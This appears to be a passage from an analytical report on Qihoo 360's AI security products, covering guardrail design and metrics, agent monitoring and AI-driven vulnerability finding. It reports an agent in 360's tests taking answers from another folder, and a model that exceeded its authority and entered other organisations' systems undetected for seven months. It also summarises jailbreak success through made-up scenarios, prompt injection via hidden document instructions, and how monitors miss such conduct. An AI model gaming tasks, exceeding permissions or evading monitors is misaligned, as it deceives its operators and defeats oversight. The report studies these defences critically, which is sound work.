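A later 360 product, Zhidun (智盾, "wisdom shield"), shows how the content guardrail works. The research institute of the state-owned telecoms company China Unicom describes it in a survey of Chinese AI security products, *人工智能安全治理白皮书（2025）* (2025). Suppose that an employee of a bank asks an internal assistant whether a customer can repay a mortgage early without a fee. With the search and record-keeping that 360 offers elsewhere in its range, the request would take this route:

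1. **Input check.** A detection module labels the question and sorts it by risk. The system refuses "red-line" questions outright. It sends sensitive ones to a separate model that writes safe answers, and harmless ones, like this one, to the main model.
2. **Retrieval.** The system searches the bank's documents for the current mortgage terms. A careful system returns only documents that this employee may read.
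3. **Generation.** The main model writes an answer from the question and the documents.
4. **Output check.** A second detection step examines the answer. If it finds a violation, the system breaks off the reply.
5. **Log.** The system records the question, the documents, the answer and the decisions of both checks, so that an auditor can later find out what went wrong.

The middle route in the first step is sensible. A filter that can only allow or refuse may refuse a history student's question about a massacre as if it were a request for help in committing one. With a third option, a student whose question is mislabeled can get a bland answer instead. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard, a family of guardrail models with openly released weights, similarly sorts text into safe, controversial and unsafe, according to Alibaba Cloud's *Best practices for safety guardrail risk detection*.

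Chatbots usually display an answer as they write it, so the output check involves a trade-off. Checking the whole answer before displaying it makes the user wait. If the guardrail checks the text piece by piece instead, the user may have read half of a forbidden answer before the system cuts it off, and a sentence that looks harmless at the start can turn out to be harmful.

### The large-model guard and the Wuzhen white paper

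By September 2025 the main product in the line was the large-model guard (大模型卫士). 环球网 reported that Hu Zhenquan, president of 360's digital security subsidiary, described it at a conference in Kunming as a combination of four agents. One checks what a model generates for false information, sensitive speech and rule violations. Another is meant to stop attackers from hijacking agents and to stop agents from exceeding their permissions. The others look for flaws in AI software and estimate which threats a system is likely to face. The product therefore deals with three of the four problems that *anquan* covers, and with part of the fourth, since an agent that exceeds its permissions may be starting to escape its owner's control.

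Two months later, on 8 November, Hu released a white paper on large-model security at the World Internet Conference in Wuzhen. It describes the main risks of running a model and two kinds of defence. The guard is external protection, which Hu compared to a bodyguard for the AI. According to 环球网, 360 builds the other kind, which he compared to built-in armour, into the platform's knowledge base, the software for building and running agents, and the program through which employees use them. *Security of large models crucial to bolster AI application* (Fan, 2025) lists government, finance and manufacturing as the fields 360 had in mind.

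A customer can put an external guard in front of almost any model, including one it cannot retrain, and 360 can update the guard as soon as a new attack appears. But the guard checks only the text that passes through it. Protection inside the platform can also use facts about who is asking, where a document came from and which tool an agent is about to use, so it can catch a request that would be harmless from a manager but improper from a temporary worker. Customers have to adopt 360's platform to get this protection, so it is better for 360's sales than the external guard.

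"Built-in" is also slightly misleading, because this armour is built into the software around the model and leaves the model itself unchanged. Changing a model's own behaviour takes training, which 360's engineers have studied separately in a paper on safety behaviour that an operator can switch.

360 also sells a testing platform called Zhijian (智鉴), which China Unicom's institute says examines computing equipment, development tools, online model services and agents. In 2025 it could recognise more than 30 kinds of model service, and its database for checking components held more than 500 known vulnerabilities. These tests are for software flaws and reveal little about whether a model lies. In September 2026 360's AI Security Lab published a broader report on evaluating models, which Cover News (2026) covered in *大模型安全测评不能只凭“聪不聪明”*. The report recommends stricter standards for riskier uses,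 such as finance and medicine, and a new test whenever a customer changes the model, its instructions, its documents or its tools. Retesting is good advice because a model that has passed may behave differently with a new database attached.

The lab uses the guard as an "examiner" before a model goes into service and as a "gatekeeper" afterwards. Using one guard for both jobs is convenient, but an attack that the examiner misses will probably get past the gatekeeper too.

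### What the performance figures mean

At a Huawei Cloud conference in June 2026, 360's chief scientist, Pan Jianfeng, said that an engine that detects malicious intentions had raised the "safety level" of mainstream models such as DeepSeek R1 from 82% to 94% (紫牛新闻, 2026, *大模型出现幻觉怎么办？*). The article does not name the test or define the safety level. If it is the share of attacks that fail, the engine cut successful attacks by two-thirds, from 18 in 100 to 6 in 100.

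The engine offers less protection against an attacker who keeps trying. If each attempt had an independent 6% chance of success, an attacker who made ten attempts would have a 46% chance of succeeding at least once, compared with 86% without the engine. Real attempts are not independent, and attackers learn from failures, so a guardrail works best when the operator also notices repeated attempts and suspends the account.

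The figure also leaves out how many harmless requests the engine blocks. A filter that blocked everything would score 100%. In an invented example, 1,000 of a million requests are harmful, and the guardrail catches 95% of those and wrongly blocks 1% of the rest. It therefore blocks 950 harmful requests and 9,990 harmless ones.

| Invented example | Harmful requests | Harmless requests | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
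| Blocked | 950 | 9,990 | 10,940 |
| Allowed | 50 | 989,010 | 989,060 |
| Total | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |

The guardrail misses 50 harmful requests, and about 91% of everything it blocks is harmless. This happens even though both error rates look low, because harmless requests are so common that 1% of them outnumber all the harmful ones nearly ten to one. Any staff who review blocked requests would spend most of their time on false alarms and might stop looking closely. Even if the engineers cut the rate of wrongful blocking to 0.1%, about half of the blocked requests would still be harmless.

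Researchers usually publish a score called F1, which combines the share of harmful items that a guardrail catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. The score runs from 0 to 100 and depends heavily on the proportion of harmful items in the test. The guardrail in the example would score about 97 on a test with equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests, but about 16 on the million requests above. A buyer should therefore ask for the two error rates and apply them to its own traffic.

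Published scores for rival products at least show what is achievable in Chinese. *OpenGuardrails* (2025) compares 14 guardrails or settings on three sets of Chinese prompts. Its own model came first with an average F1 of 87.4, and Meta's Llama Guard 3 scored 68.3. The results support 360's use of small monitoring models, because a model more than ten times larger scored only a few points higher. On its more lenient setting, the smallest Qwen3Guard, with 0.6 billion parameters, scored 81.7, while the 8-billion-parameter version scored 85.6 and the 4-billion-parameter version scored slightly higher than that.

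*CHILLGuard* (2026) says guardrails make many of their mistakes on Chinese text because they are poorly adapted to Chinese regulations, culture and indirect expressions. Its model, trained on about 405,000 examples, scored 89.77 on a new test of more than 50,000 examples. That was 16% better than the strict version of Qwen3Guard with 8 billion parameters, which implies that Qwen3Guard scored about 77. The same version of Qwen3Guard averaged 81.4 on the prompts in *OpenGuardrails*. Both papers rank their own product first, which is common when developers choose the test.

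For that reason, independent tests would be better evidence than Pan's figure. In November 2026 ITBear (2026) ran the headline *360安全大模型跻身国际AI安全评测全球第一梯队*, which puts 360's security large model in the top tier of an international AI *anquan* evaluation. That model is a different product from the guard, so its result does not show that the guard performs well.

360 has itself argued for outside testing. In September 2026, after Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind had called for a global slowdown in frontier AI, 360 replied that a slowdown only gains time and that safety cannot depend on developers checking themselves, according to 钛媒体. It offered its own services as an independent third party. The argument is sound, and it applies equally to 360, which develops models and sells the guard meant to supervise them. The 2015 dispute over its antivirus certifications is another reason for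 360 to accept such tests.

### When both models make the same mistake

A supervising model is useful only if it makes different mistakes from the model it supervises. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the main model wrongly answers 10 of every 100 attacks and the guard misses 10 of every 100. If their mistakes are unrelated, only one attack in 100 gets past both, but if they fail on the same attacks, ten do, as many as without the guard.

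A Chinese test of 38 models suggests that mistakes often do overlap. Dongbi Technology Data and researchers at Shanghai University of Finance and Economics put 313 dangerous questions about science and technology to models from China and abroad, as 沈 (2026) reported in *《全球大语言模型科技安全防范能力测评报告》发布*. Direct requests succeeded 7.6% of the time, but 53.8% succeeded when the testers wrapped the request in a made-up scenario and added examples to lead the model on. According to the test report, all the models share this weakness, and 21 of them refused fewer than half of such requests. The testers studied models that answer questions, not guardrails, which have a simpler task. Still, developers train both on similar text, so a story that hides a question's purpose from an answering model may also hide it from a guardrail.

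Zhou's design partly addresses the risk that both models make the same mistakes, since a small model trained for one task differs from a large general one. But a small filter may lack the chemistry knowledge needed to recognise a question about an early step in making a nerve agent. 360 could make shared mistakes less likely by using different base models and training data, and by adding checks that don't rely on models, such as fixed rules about which files an agent may open.

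The testers concluded that developers should build safety into a model's behaviour rather than rely on external keyword blocking. 360's guard uses models as well as rules, so the criticism only partly applies to it. But a customer that bought an external guard as a substitute for a well-trained model would be making the mistake the testers warned about.

### What search can correct

Search works best against hallucination when a reliable document contains the answer. In the mortgage example, the model can take the fee from the bank's current terms instead of relying on its training data. The auditor can then check the answer against that document, which is hard to do when the answer comes from training data alone.

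The method can fail in several ways. The search may return last year's terms or those for a different mortgage. The model may misread the right document, or make up an answer when it finds nothing. It may also ignore the employee's request and follow instructions that someone has hidden in a document. Each failure needs its own remedy, such as deleting old documents or requiring the model to report that it found nothing. Links to the sources can also help, but only if someone opens them.

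Better accuracy does not make a model safe. In the Dongbi test, 80.5% of the models' answers were fairly reliable, and 55.1% combined high reliability with a high risk of misuse. A search engine would make such answers more accurate and so more useful to a criminal. Two of Zhou's four principles, credibility and goodness, can therefore conflict when a model answers a dangerous question.

In June 2026 Pan added another technique, a "world cognition model" that holds structured knowledge about the task and uses it to guide and limit the language model's reasoning. According to 紫牛新闻, this suppresses hallucination "at the root". That claim is hard to reconcile with the rest of Pan's speech, which described uncertainty as inherent to language models, impossible to patch out, and the source of their ability to handle open-ended tasks. If Pan is right, 360 can reduce hallucination and catch some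 of it but cannot eliminate its cause.

### From checking words to limiting actions

An output filter checks text, so it can miss harm that an agent does through its actions. In 360's tests, one agent took its answers from another folder without writing anything forbidden. A content filter would have passed each command, because agents routinely open folders and copy files. To detect the problem, a monitor needs information about the task, the acceptable ways of doing it, and the agent's actions over many steps. A guardrail's success in blocking pornography or bomb recipes is almost no evidence that it can detect this kind of behavior.

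360's engineers seem to understand the difference, and their case for layered defence is reasonable. In its evaluation report, the company says that a model cannot avoid every danger on its own and so needs outside protection. Pan's version has three layers, which check intentions, correct reasoning and limit behaviour. The third layer runs each agent in a closed environment, monitors it for unusual actions and automatically restores an earlier state if something goes wrong. Pan also warned that when agents work together, one agent's error becomes the next one's input and may grow, so checking only the final answer would be too late.

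The behaviour layer offers the most protection against loss of control. If an agent's account cannot open the folder with the answers, the agent's motives don't matter much. But agents need access to do the work customers buy them for. An agent that arranges purchases needs permission to spend money, and one that runs a factory's computers needs wide access to them. Automatic recovery helps with a damaged file, but it cannot recall an email or undo a payment that has left the bank.

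Zhao Zhiguo, a former chief engineer of China's industry ministry, described a related problem at the 2026 Internet Security Conference, which Zhou chairs. 赖 and 黄 (2026) report in *筑牢智能体发展安全防线* that Zhao saw the risk spreading from technical faults to decisions that run out of control, which he called inherent in agents that decide for themselves. Agents operate systems much as people do, and an agent with an employee's login looks like the employee, so defences that check identity may stop working. A guard could respond by giving every agent its own identity and narrower permissions than the person it works for.

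Monitoring after the event has limits too. 钛媒体's September report mentions an Anthropic model that exceeded its authority and entered other organisations' systems, which Anthropic's own checks failed to notice for seven months. 360 uses such cases to argue for outside inspectors. These cases also show that a company can overlook what is in its own records, and an outsider with the same records might have done no better.

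None of this is unique to 360. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state research institute, wrote in *人工智能安全治理蓝皮书* (2026) that defences for AI were still at an exploratory stage and that testing was becoming harder. Using several layers is the right response to this uncertainty, because no single check is good enough. To show how much protection its three layers provide together, 360 would have to publish trials in which capable agents try to get past all of them at once.

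### Demand from Chinese regulation

Chinese companies need content filters to comply with regulation, regardless of Zhou's warnings. China's interim rules on generative AI services took effect in August 2023, two months before Zhou presented the four principles, and the draft standard that followed dealt mostly with forbidden output. *ChineseSafe* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2024) is a test of 205,034 examples designed to match the country's rules on internet content. It adds categories that matter especially in China: political sensitivity, pornography, and words disguised with characters that look or sound alike. Many models failed on some types of content, which Zhang and colleagues describe as a legal risk for the companies behind them.

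According to China Unicom's institute, a platform from Zhejiang University evaluated 16 large models for the Cyberspace Administration of China, which oversees internet content. Developers facing such a test have a reason to buy a guardrail even if they aren't worried about AI threatening human survival.

Several companies compete for this business. Alibaba Cloud's *Features* lists politically sensitive content, pornography and violence among the basic risks that its guardrail detects, and the company warns customers of "substantial compliance and social risks" in *What is AI Guardrails*. *生成式AI安全白皮书* (2025), from ByteDance's cloud business Volcano Engine, puts regulatory compliance first in its chapter on the risks of generative AI, ahead of data privacy. The security company QiAnXin sells a product with the same Chinese name as 360's guard.

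360's sales pitch follows the rules closely. In Kunming, Hu called content security the "lifeline" of companies that offer AI services across borders, because their models' output must be accurate and meet the state's requirements for data leaving the country. 360 and China Telecom's Yunnan branch launched a joint platform for such companies at the same event.

The guard's existence is therefore weak evidence that Zhou's warnings changed the company. Content rules do not explain its controls on agents, but the product cannot have been a response to Zhou's later speeches about loss of control. 360 was already advertising protection against hijacked and overreaching agents in September 2025, almost a year before loss of control became his main subject. The product may, however, owe something to the agent framework of 2023.

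## AI for cyber defence: the security large model and the 2026 vulnerability-finding system

Besides guardrails, which protect an organisation from the faults and misuse of its own AI, 360 sells products that defend against hackers, many of whom now use AI themselves. This line began with the security large model in August 2023. Tulongfeng, a system that searches software for vulnerabilities, followed in June 2026. Zhou called it China's version of the American model Mythos.

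### What the security large model does

A security operations centre is the team that watches an organisation's network for intruders. Detection software sends the team an alert whenever something looks unusual, and most alerts turn out to be harmless. Suppose a centre receives 10,000 alerts a day and each takes a person five minutes to check. Checking them all would take about 104 people working eight-hour shifts. Few organisations employ that many analysts, so some alerts go unread, and one of those may come from a real intruder.

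The security large model does much of this first reading. If an office computer sends an unusually large file abroad at three in the morning, the model can compare the event with records of known attacks, work out which other machines the intruder has reached, map the attack's route, suggest who is behind it and write a report. 环球网 lists all of these among the model's functions. The model works through agents that call 360's existing security programs, so it is more useful to a customer who already owns them.

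Zhou described the design in a July 2024 interview with Ma (*360 Group invest in cybersecurity large models*, 2024). The model consists of six smaller models, one each for detecting attacks, running daily operations, tracing attackers, managing security knowledge, protecting data, and checking code for vulnerabilities. Zhou hoped they would ease the shortage of security experts and speed up responses to attacks. The sixth model had the same purpose as Tulongfeng, which followed two years later.

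360 built the first version on Zhinao and trained it further on the company's own records of attacks, viruses and vulnerabilities. This gave 360 an advantage over companies that only make language models, because a general model's training data may include a lot of web text about hacking but few of the private records that analysts work with.

The security model also inherits Zhinao's weaknesses. Hallucination is particularly dangerous when the model suggests who carried out an attack, because an invented detail could lead a company to suspect the wrong employee or a government to blame the wrong country. An analyst should therefore check the evidence for any such suggestion, which reduces the time the model saves.

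By 2026, 360 was calling the security model a base model of its own, and when Zhou explained the limits of Tulongfeng, he talked about China's open-source models in general. Zhinao therefore seems less important to the newest security products than it was to the first.

360 gave the security model away with its standard products and as a free upgrade for existing customers, which let it put the model into many networks quickly. Because the model was free, it is impossible to tell from sales whether customers would have paid for it.

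### First place in the 2023 CCID ranking

CCID Consulting, which belongs to a research institute under China's industry ministry, ranked 360's security large model first in a report on the Chinese market in 2023. The report compared eight vendors: 360, QiAnXin, Sangfor, NSFOCUS, Topsec, Venustech, DBAPPSecurity and Knownsec.

The ranking covered three layers: technology (a vendor's data, computing power and algorithms), capability (the model's grasp of security tasks) and application (practical uses). According to 环球网, 360 led in all three and stood out most in data and computing power.

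Those two strengths are resources, and a vendor with large archives and many chips would score well on them even if its model detected intruders poorly. 环球网's account gives no figures for detection rates, false alarms or hours saved, which a buyer would want to know first. The products were also very new, since 360 had released version 1.0 only in August 2023.

The same article describes 360 as the only company to have put such AI to practical use, which is hard to reconcile with a ranking that compared eight vendors on practical uses. Either the other seven had none and 360 won that layer without competition, or the article's claim is wrong. The ranking is reasonable evidence that 360 started early and had good data, but poor evidence that its model defended networks better than its rivals' models did.

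### Mythos and the "cyber nuclear weapon"

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that finds unknown software vulnerabilities by itself and can write programs that exploit them. Anthropic withheld it from the public and gave access to selected organisations through Project Glasswing, so that they could repair their software before attackers gained similar capabilities.

That June the US government barred foreigners from using Mythos 5 and its restricted public version, Fable 5. Anthropic could not tell which of its users were foreign, so it shut both models down for everyone. Zhou made the ban a central part of his keynote at the Internet Security Conference, ISC.AI 2026, on 24 June. His conclusion, which he used as the title, was that China must have its own Mythos.

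His argument, in the transcript published as Sina's *ISC.AI 2026 周鸿祎演讲全文* (2026), starts from scarcity. For 30 years, he said, defenders survived because vulnerabilities were hard to find. Only a few experts could do it, and even for them it was like winning the lottery, so a good one could sell for millions of dollars on the black market. AI removes this protection in four ways:

- It finds vulnerabilities faster, so an attacker may exploit a flaw within hours of the release of the patch that reveals it.
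- It finds more of them, including old ones that experts have missed for decades.
- It lowers the cost, to less than $1,000 of computing power for a valuable vulnerability.
- It lets people without a hacker's skills carry out attacks.

Zhou had good examples. Mythos found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and a 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg. His figures are less rigorous. He said that costs had fallen a thousandfold, which seems to come from comparing a black-market price of $1 million with a computing bill of $1,000. The price includes the seller's profit and the value of secrecy, while the bill leaves out the people who check the results, so the comparison doesn't measure how far costs have fallen, though they clearly have.

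Zhou argued that whoever can keep finding vulnerabilities holds a "cyber nuclear weapon", because opponents do not know which flaws the finder has discovered or how many. Glasswing gives this ability to more than 200 organisations in 15 countries and excludes Chinese companies. Zhou therefore expected China to become transparent to its rivals for a second time. The first time, foreign hacking groups hid undetected inside Chinese networks, a problem he said 360 had spent 20 years solving. This time, copies of hacker agents would attack simultaneously and be too fast and too numerous for a handful of human analysts.

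Nuclear war never came, he said, "because both sides had nuclear weapons and deterred each other", as translated in The Decoder's *Chinese cybersecurity firm builds AI tools to rival Mythos*. He argued that China needed an equivalent deterrent.

The comparison works poorly for vulnerabilities. A country can show its enemies a missile and still have it, but if it shows them a vulnerability, they will repair the software and the vulnerability will be useless as a weapon. It can reveal only its skill at finding such flaws, and the threat is credible only if it keeps some of them secret and unrepaired. Deterrence thus conflicts with Zhou's other aim, which 360's launch release describes as letting China see and patch its own vulnerabilities first. If 360 reports an Office vulnerability to Microsoft, it will soon be useless as a threat, but keeping it secret leaves Chinese users of Office exposed,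 along with everyone else.

Zhou's defensive argument does not depend on deterrence. If rivals can use AI to search Chinese software for vulnerabilities, Chinese companies are safer if they do the same.

Zhou had a business reason, as well as a national one, to treat Mythos as an emergency and respond with Tulongfeng. He expected model makers to displace traditional security vendors such as 360, and shares in American security companies had fallen sharply after news of the model.

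### A team of agents

Zhou did not think 360 could copy Anthropic's method, which he said relied on the strongest model, the most computing power and the best chips. He said China's base models, the general models on which companies build their products, were still 20% to 30% behind. He compared the American approach to training a genius hacker and 360's to organising a professional team, according to AsiaOne's *China's 360 says it has developed tools to match Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

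CBINews' *360发布AI漏洞挖掘工具，周鸿祎称超过Anthropic Mythos* (2026) outlines how Tulongfeng searches for vulnerabilities. The system divides the work among several agents. Some identify which parts of a program outsiders can reach and which would do the most damage if they failed. Others follow data through the code to find places where the program handles it unsafely. The system then tests each suspected flaw in a sealed copy of the software and keeps only those the test confirms. Afterwards, the agents review their work to improve the next search.

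Engineers call the software that coordinates such agents a harness. It controls what information the model receives, which tools it can use and the order of the work. In *让Agent挖漏洞*, Li (2026) reports Zhou's estimate that a good harness could make an 80-point model perform like a 90-point one. 360 also feeds the system the company's own data, including 38 billion attack samples and more than six billion malware samples. It used some of this data to train a specialised model and turned some into instructions that the agents can look up.

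Zhou said that Tulongfeng finds fewer vulnerabilities than a line-by-line search would, but that each one is confirmed rather than suspected.

He also claimed that only 360 had made this approach work, but Tencent had published a counterexample two months earlier. Its paper *Discovering 33 zero-day vulnerabilities* (2026) describes Blue Team Bot, a system of several agents that also finds vulnerabilities automatically, though 360's system may be larger. (A zero-day is a vulnerability that the software's maker does not yet know about.)

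Tulongfeng's companion system, Yitianzhen, defends networks. It plans its own tasks, judges alerts, and coordinates the response with little human involvement. Zhou argued that people will never find every vulnerability, so defenders also need machines that react as fast as the attackers' machines. He described this as a move from a "human wave" to "autopilot".

360 announced the two products together, and the launch release presents both as released, but Yitianzhen, the tool that stops intruders, was less ready. Wallstreetcn's *当漏洞正被AI重新定价* (2026) said 360 planned to launch Yitianzhen, and Li still called it forthcoming on 8 July. By early September, 360 was describing it as launched. The vulnerability-finding tool was therefore working first, although Zhou had justified both products by citing the danger of foreign attack.

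Zhou also told reporters at the conference that it was highly dangerous to put agents with open-ended reasoning inside a company's network, because nobody can predict which tools they will use or what they will do with them. He preferred agents that follow a fixed workflow within set permissions. Yitianzhen partly conflicts with this preference, because a defence system that plans its own tasks and can act across a network needs some of the freedom he warned against. Strict permissions can reduce the danger, but a system allowed to disconnect only one suspicious laptop may fail to stop a fast attack. One allowed to shut down a hospital's servers could cause the kind of damage it exists to prevent.

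### The alliance with Chinese suppliers

At the same conference, Zhou founded an alliance called Panshi Zhidun (磐石之盾, "shield of rock"), which he compared to Glasswing. Its members get early access to Tulongfeng and Yitianzhen. The launch release lists ten members, including the chip designers Phytium, Hygon and Biren, the operating-system makers Kylin and UnionTech, the database company Dameng and China Mobile's cloud business. Wallstreetcn put the number of suppliers at 20.

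Many of these companies make Chinese replacements for foreign technology, which government offices and state-owned companies are adopting. One flaw in a common operating system could therefore expose thousands of organisations at once. The alliance is the most clearly defensive part of the launch, because a supplier that learns of a flaw in its own code can repair it. It also helps 360 commercially by bringing its tools into the products its government customers are buying.

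Most of the vulnerabilities that 360 advertises finding are in other companies' software, including Windows, Office, Excel and Android, and the foreign AI tools OpenClaw, Flowise, OpenAI Codex and Claude Code. There may be innocent reasons for this. Chinese organisations use Windows and Office too, flaws in famous products make better publicity, and a Chinese supplier may not want customers to hear about flaws in its products. But outsiders can see much less of any work on Chinese software, which would best support Zhou's defensive argument.

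### How many of the vulnerabilities are real?

360 announced in June that Tulongfeng had found 3,432 vulnerabilities and that regulators had confirmed 105 of them, about 3%. CBINews described all 105 as high-risk, but 360's release called only several of them that. The total reported has since grown much faster than the number confirmed.

| Date in 2026 | Vulnerabilities found | Officially confirmed | Share confirmed |
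|---|---|---|---|
| April | Close to 1,000 | No figure | – |
| 24 June | 3,432 | 105 | 3.1% |
| 2 September | More than 10,000 | 212 | About 2% |
| 30 October | More than 15,000 | No figure | – |

The April figure, reported in Insurance Journal's *China’s 360 Hunts Software Flaws With AI, Echoing Mythos* (2026), is for the same system before it got its current name. The September figures come from 360's publicity for the Tianjin forum. Between June and September, the total rose by at least 6,568 and the confirmations by 107, so officials confirmed fewer than two vulnerabilities for every hundred new finds.

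Regulators confirmed 105 of the 3,432 June finds, about 3%, so at least that many were real in their judgement. The other 97% were not necessarily false, because regulators can confirm only the reports they have received and had time to examine, and 360 did not announce how many it had submitted. The 105 confirmations would be an excellent result if 360 had submitted 110 reports, but a terrible one if it had submitted all 3,432 and regulators had rejected the rest.

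When Zhou says every find is "confirmed", he means that 360 itself tested it in a sealed copy of the software. A visible failure in that test is good evidence that a fault exists, but weaker evidence that the fault is serious or new. Zhou said in his keynote that an ordinary bug makes a program crash or misbehave, while a vulnerability lets an attacker in. A system that counted every crash as a vulnerability could reach 10,000 quickly.

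It is just as hard for a single company to judge whether a flaw it finds is new. 360 said it discovered a vulnerability in the core of Windows, CVE-2026-24293, but Microsoft credits researchers from Taiwan and South Korea, according to SecurityWeek's *Chinese Cybersecurity Firm’s AI Hacking Claims Draw Comparisons to Claude Mythos*. 360 may have found it independently and reported it later. Such overlap will become more common as several companies use similar systems to search the same popular programs, and each may count the same flaw as its own discovery.

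Other AI bug-finding efforts besides 360's also have a large gap between finds and settled cases. Li reports that by May the Glasswing members had used Mythos to find more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities, over 99% of them still unrepaired. In April, SecurityWeek noted that Anthropic was credited with only a few dozen in public records. People check and repair software far more slowly than AI finds its flaws. At last summer's pace, officials would need more than 17 years to confirm the vulnerabilities 360 had announced by September.

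The Glasswing total also includes only serious vulnerabilities, while 360's includes all of them. 360 has also reported large numbers of vulnerabilities without Tulongfeng. According to Li, it has reported 250,000 to regulators in about 20 years, an average of 12,500 a year. Many of those were probably minor, but the number makes 3,432 look less like a breakthrough in quantity.

Statements from software makers are more useful than a total count of vulnerabilities, because the maker knows the code and has no reason to flatter the finder. Mozilla said that Mythos had helped it find more than 270 vulnerabilities in its Firefox browser. Zhou said that Microsoft had recognised three old vulnerabilities found by Tulongfeng: a five-year-old one in Windows, an eight-year-old one in Office and a ten-year-old one in Excel. He also said that OpenClaw's creator had acknowledged the vulnerabilities Tulongfeng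 found there, four in core components and 23 in related software. These cases are better evidence of the system's quality than the total of 3,432, though the credit for the Windows core flaw shows why a buyer should look up each one.

### Equal to Mythos with a weaker model

Zhou claimed in the same speech that Chinese base models were 20% to 30% behind and that Tulongfeng matched the abilities of Mythos. Both claims can be true, because the first is about models and the second is about a complete system. CBINews reported a stronger claim, that Tulongfeng was ahead of Mythos in some respects.

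As a hypothetical example, suppose that finding a vulnerability takes ten steps and that one failed step ruins the search. A strong model succeeds at each step 95% of the time, and a weaker one 76% of the time, which is 20% less. The strong model then completes about 60% of its searches and the weaker one about 6%. Now add a harness that detects every failed step and allows one retry. If the two tries are independent, the weaker model's success rate at each step rises to about 94%, and it completes about 55% of its searches, nearly as many as the strong model without a harness.

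| Invented example | Success per step | Searches completed |
|---|---|---|
| Strong model alone | 95% | 60% |
| Weaker model alone | 76% | 6% |
| Weaker model with harness | 94% | 55% |
| Strong model with harness | 99.75% | 98% |

The last row shows the weakness in Zhou's argument. Anthropic can build a harness too, and a strong model with a harness is ahead again. 360's expertise and data may still make its harness better than others, but Zhou would have to compare complete systems to show that. Real agents also miss some of their own mistakes and repeat others on the second try, so the gain from a harness would be smaller than in the example.

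He may also have meant equality in a narrower sense. Li reports that Tulongfeng can find the three main kinds of vulnerability, and that Zhou regarded this as having the same ability as Mythos. Two systems can be equal in this sense even if one misses far more vulnerabilities than the other.

The gap in base models can also change. A week after Zhou's speech, Antipov (2026), in *Qihoo 360*, reported that GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, had beaten the latest Claude versions then available at finding vulnerabilities in tests by researchers at the security company Semgrep. A better open model would help 360, which could put it inside the same harness, but it would also help 360's competitors and any attacker who downloads it.

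### Outside assessments since the launch

The fullest independent assessment predates the launch. Eugenio Benincasa, who studies Chinese cybersecurity at ETH Zurich, examined 360's claims in April, after the company had won the Tianfu Cup, a Chinese hacking contest. 360 said that its AI had contributed to about half of the vulnerabilities the company found there, and that an agent had needed only minutes to find a critical flaw in Office that had gone unnoticed for about eight years.

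Benincasa considered the system significant but not yet a match for the reasoning that Anthropic described in Mythos. He compared it to Google's Big Sleep, which speeds up separate stages of the research but does not run the whole search on its own. By June, 360 described its system as going from first suspicion to tested result without a break. It is unclear from Benincasa's comparison whether the company had improved the system in two months or was only describing it more favourably.

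Jie Tang, the Tsinghua University professor who founded Z.ai, estimated around the time of the launch that a Chinese model of the Mythos class would arrive before the first quarter of 2027. This implies that he thought no Chinese model had yet reached that level. His estimate does not contradict Zhou's claim, which was about a system rather than a model.

Much better evidence came in October from CyberGym, an international benchmark in which an AI system receives a real program's code and a description of a known vulnerability, and must produce an input that triggers the flaw. Tulongfeng ranked first with an average of 99.4% on 1,507 tasks, ahead of systems from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, according to Caijing's *刷新世界纪录！360图龙锋以99.4%漏洞挖掘成功率登顶CyberGym* (2026). It failed 11, eight and nine tasks in three full runs. Such consistent scores are unlikely to be luck, which makes this a strong result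 for the agent approach.

The headline calls this a success rate for finding vulnerabilities, while the article correctly calls it a rate for reproducing them. The difference matters for Zhou's claim because reproducing a known vulnerability is easier than finding one without knowing whether any exists. The vulnerabilities in the benchmark are also historical, so a model may have read about some of them during training. When a system fails only about nine of 1,507 tasks, the benchmark has almost no room left to show that one leading system is better than another.

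Other recognition is harder to interpret. Tulongfeng was the first product to pass the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology's evaluation of vulnerability-finding agents, but being first shows little about how high the standard was. 紫牛新闻 reported that in November the World Internet Conference chose it as a model case, the only one about finding vulnerabilities with AI. Zhou chairs that organisation's AI committee, so it is not a disinterested judge. Customer use may be more informative in time. By the end of October, more than 500 companies in fields including finance, energy and manufacturing had connected to Tulongfeng for security tests.

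### Defence, attack and the state

Zhou openly described AI that finds vulnerabilities, such as 360's system, as a national strategic asset that can both protect critical infrastructure and give an advantage in attack. OODA Loop's *China's Mythos Moment* observes that both Washington and Beijing present such systems as defensive. The two uses can't be told apart from the technology alone, because defenders and attackers begin with the same search and differ only in whether they then report a flaw for repair or keep it.

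360 is not entirely free to decide which of these happens. Chinese rules require companies and researchers to report vulnerabilities to the government before disclosing them publicly, and Benincasa thinks this requirement may matter more than any technical comparison with Mythos. According to Antipov's summary of a Forbes report, Dakota Cary, a China specialist at Georgetown University, found that 360 had passed at least 35 vulnerabilities a year through a national vulnerability database. The Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency, runs the database. The database's operators have published some entries late, which would give the ministry time to use those vulnerabilities in secret operations.

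Officials may delay publishing a vulnerability because no patch exists yet, so a delay does not prove that spies used any particular vulnerability from 360. But Cary's concern becomes more serious as the numbers rise. If even a small share were serious, 10,000 vulnerabilities in a few months, most of them still unrepaired, would be far more useful to an intelligence agency than a few dozen reports a year.

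360 answers that it pushes software makers to confirm and repair the flaws it finds, and the Microsoft cases suggest that it sometimes does. In the keynote, Zhou cited press reports that American security agencies might get priority access to Mythos, and said that Washington would not miss the chance to use it as a weapon. That gives China a reason to want the same capability, but it does not make the capability safer for the people whose software contains the flaws.

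360 could make its defensive purpose more credible by publishing when it found each vulnerability, when it told the maker and when it told the state. These dates would show whether Microsoft and other foreign companies learn of flaws in their products in time. 360 would have little to lose by publishing the dates in cases where it has behaved well, although Chinese rules may limit what it can publish.

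Of all 360's AI work, its cyber-defence systems show the clearest connection between Zhou's warnings and what the company built. The security large model came six months after his February 2023 warning about phishing. Li reports that Tulongfeng had been a main research project for two years by the time it launched, so the work began well before Anthropic's Mythos was publicly known. The CyberGym score shows that the engineering was serious, and Mythos gave 360 a system to compare it with.

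360 had searched for vulnerabilities and hunted foreign hackers for two decades, and a security company would have wanted AI for both jobs even without Zhou's warnings. The order of events therefore does not prove that the warnings led to the work. These warnings are also about outside attackers, the threat 360 has always sold protection against.

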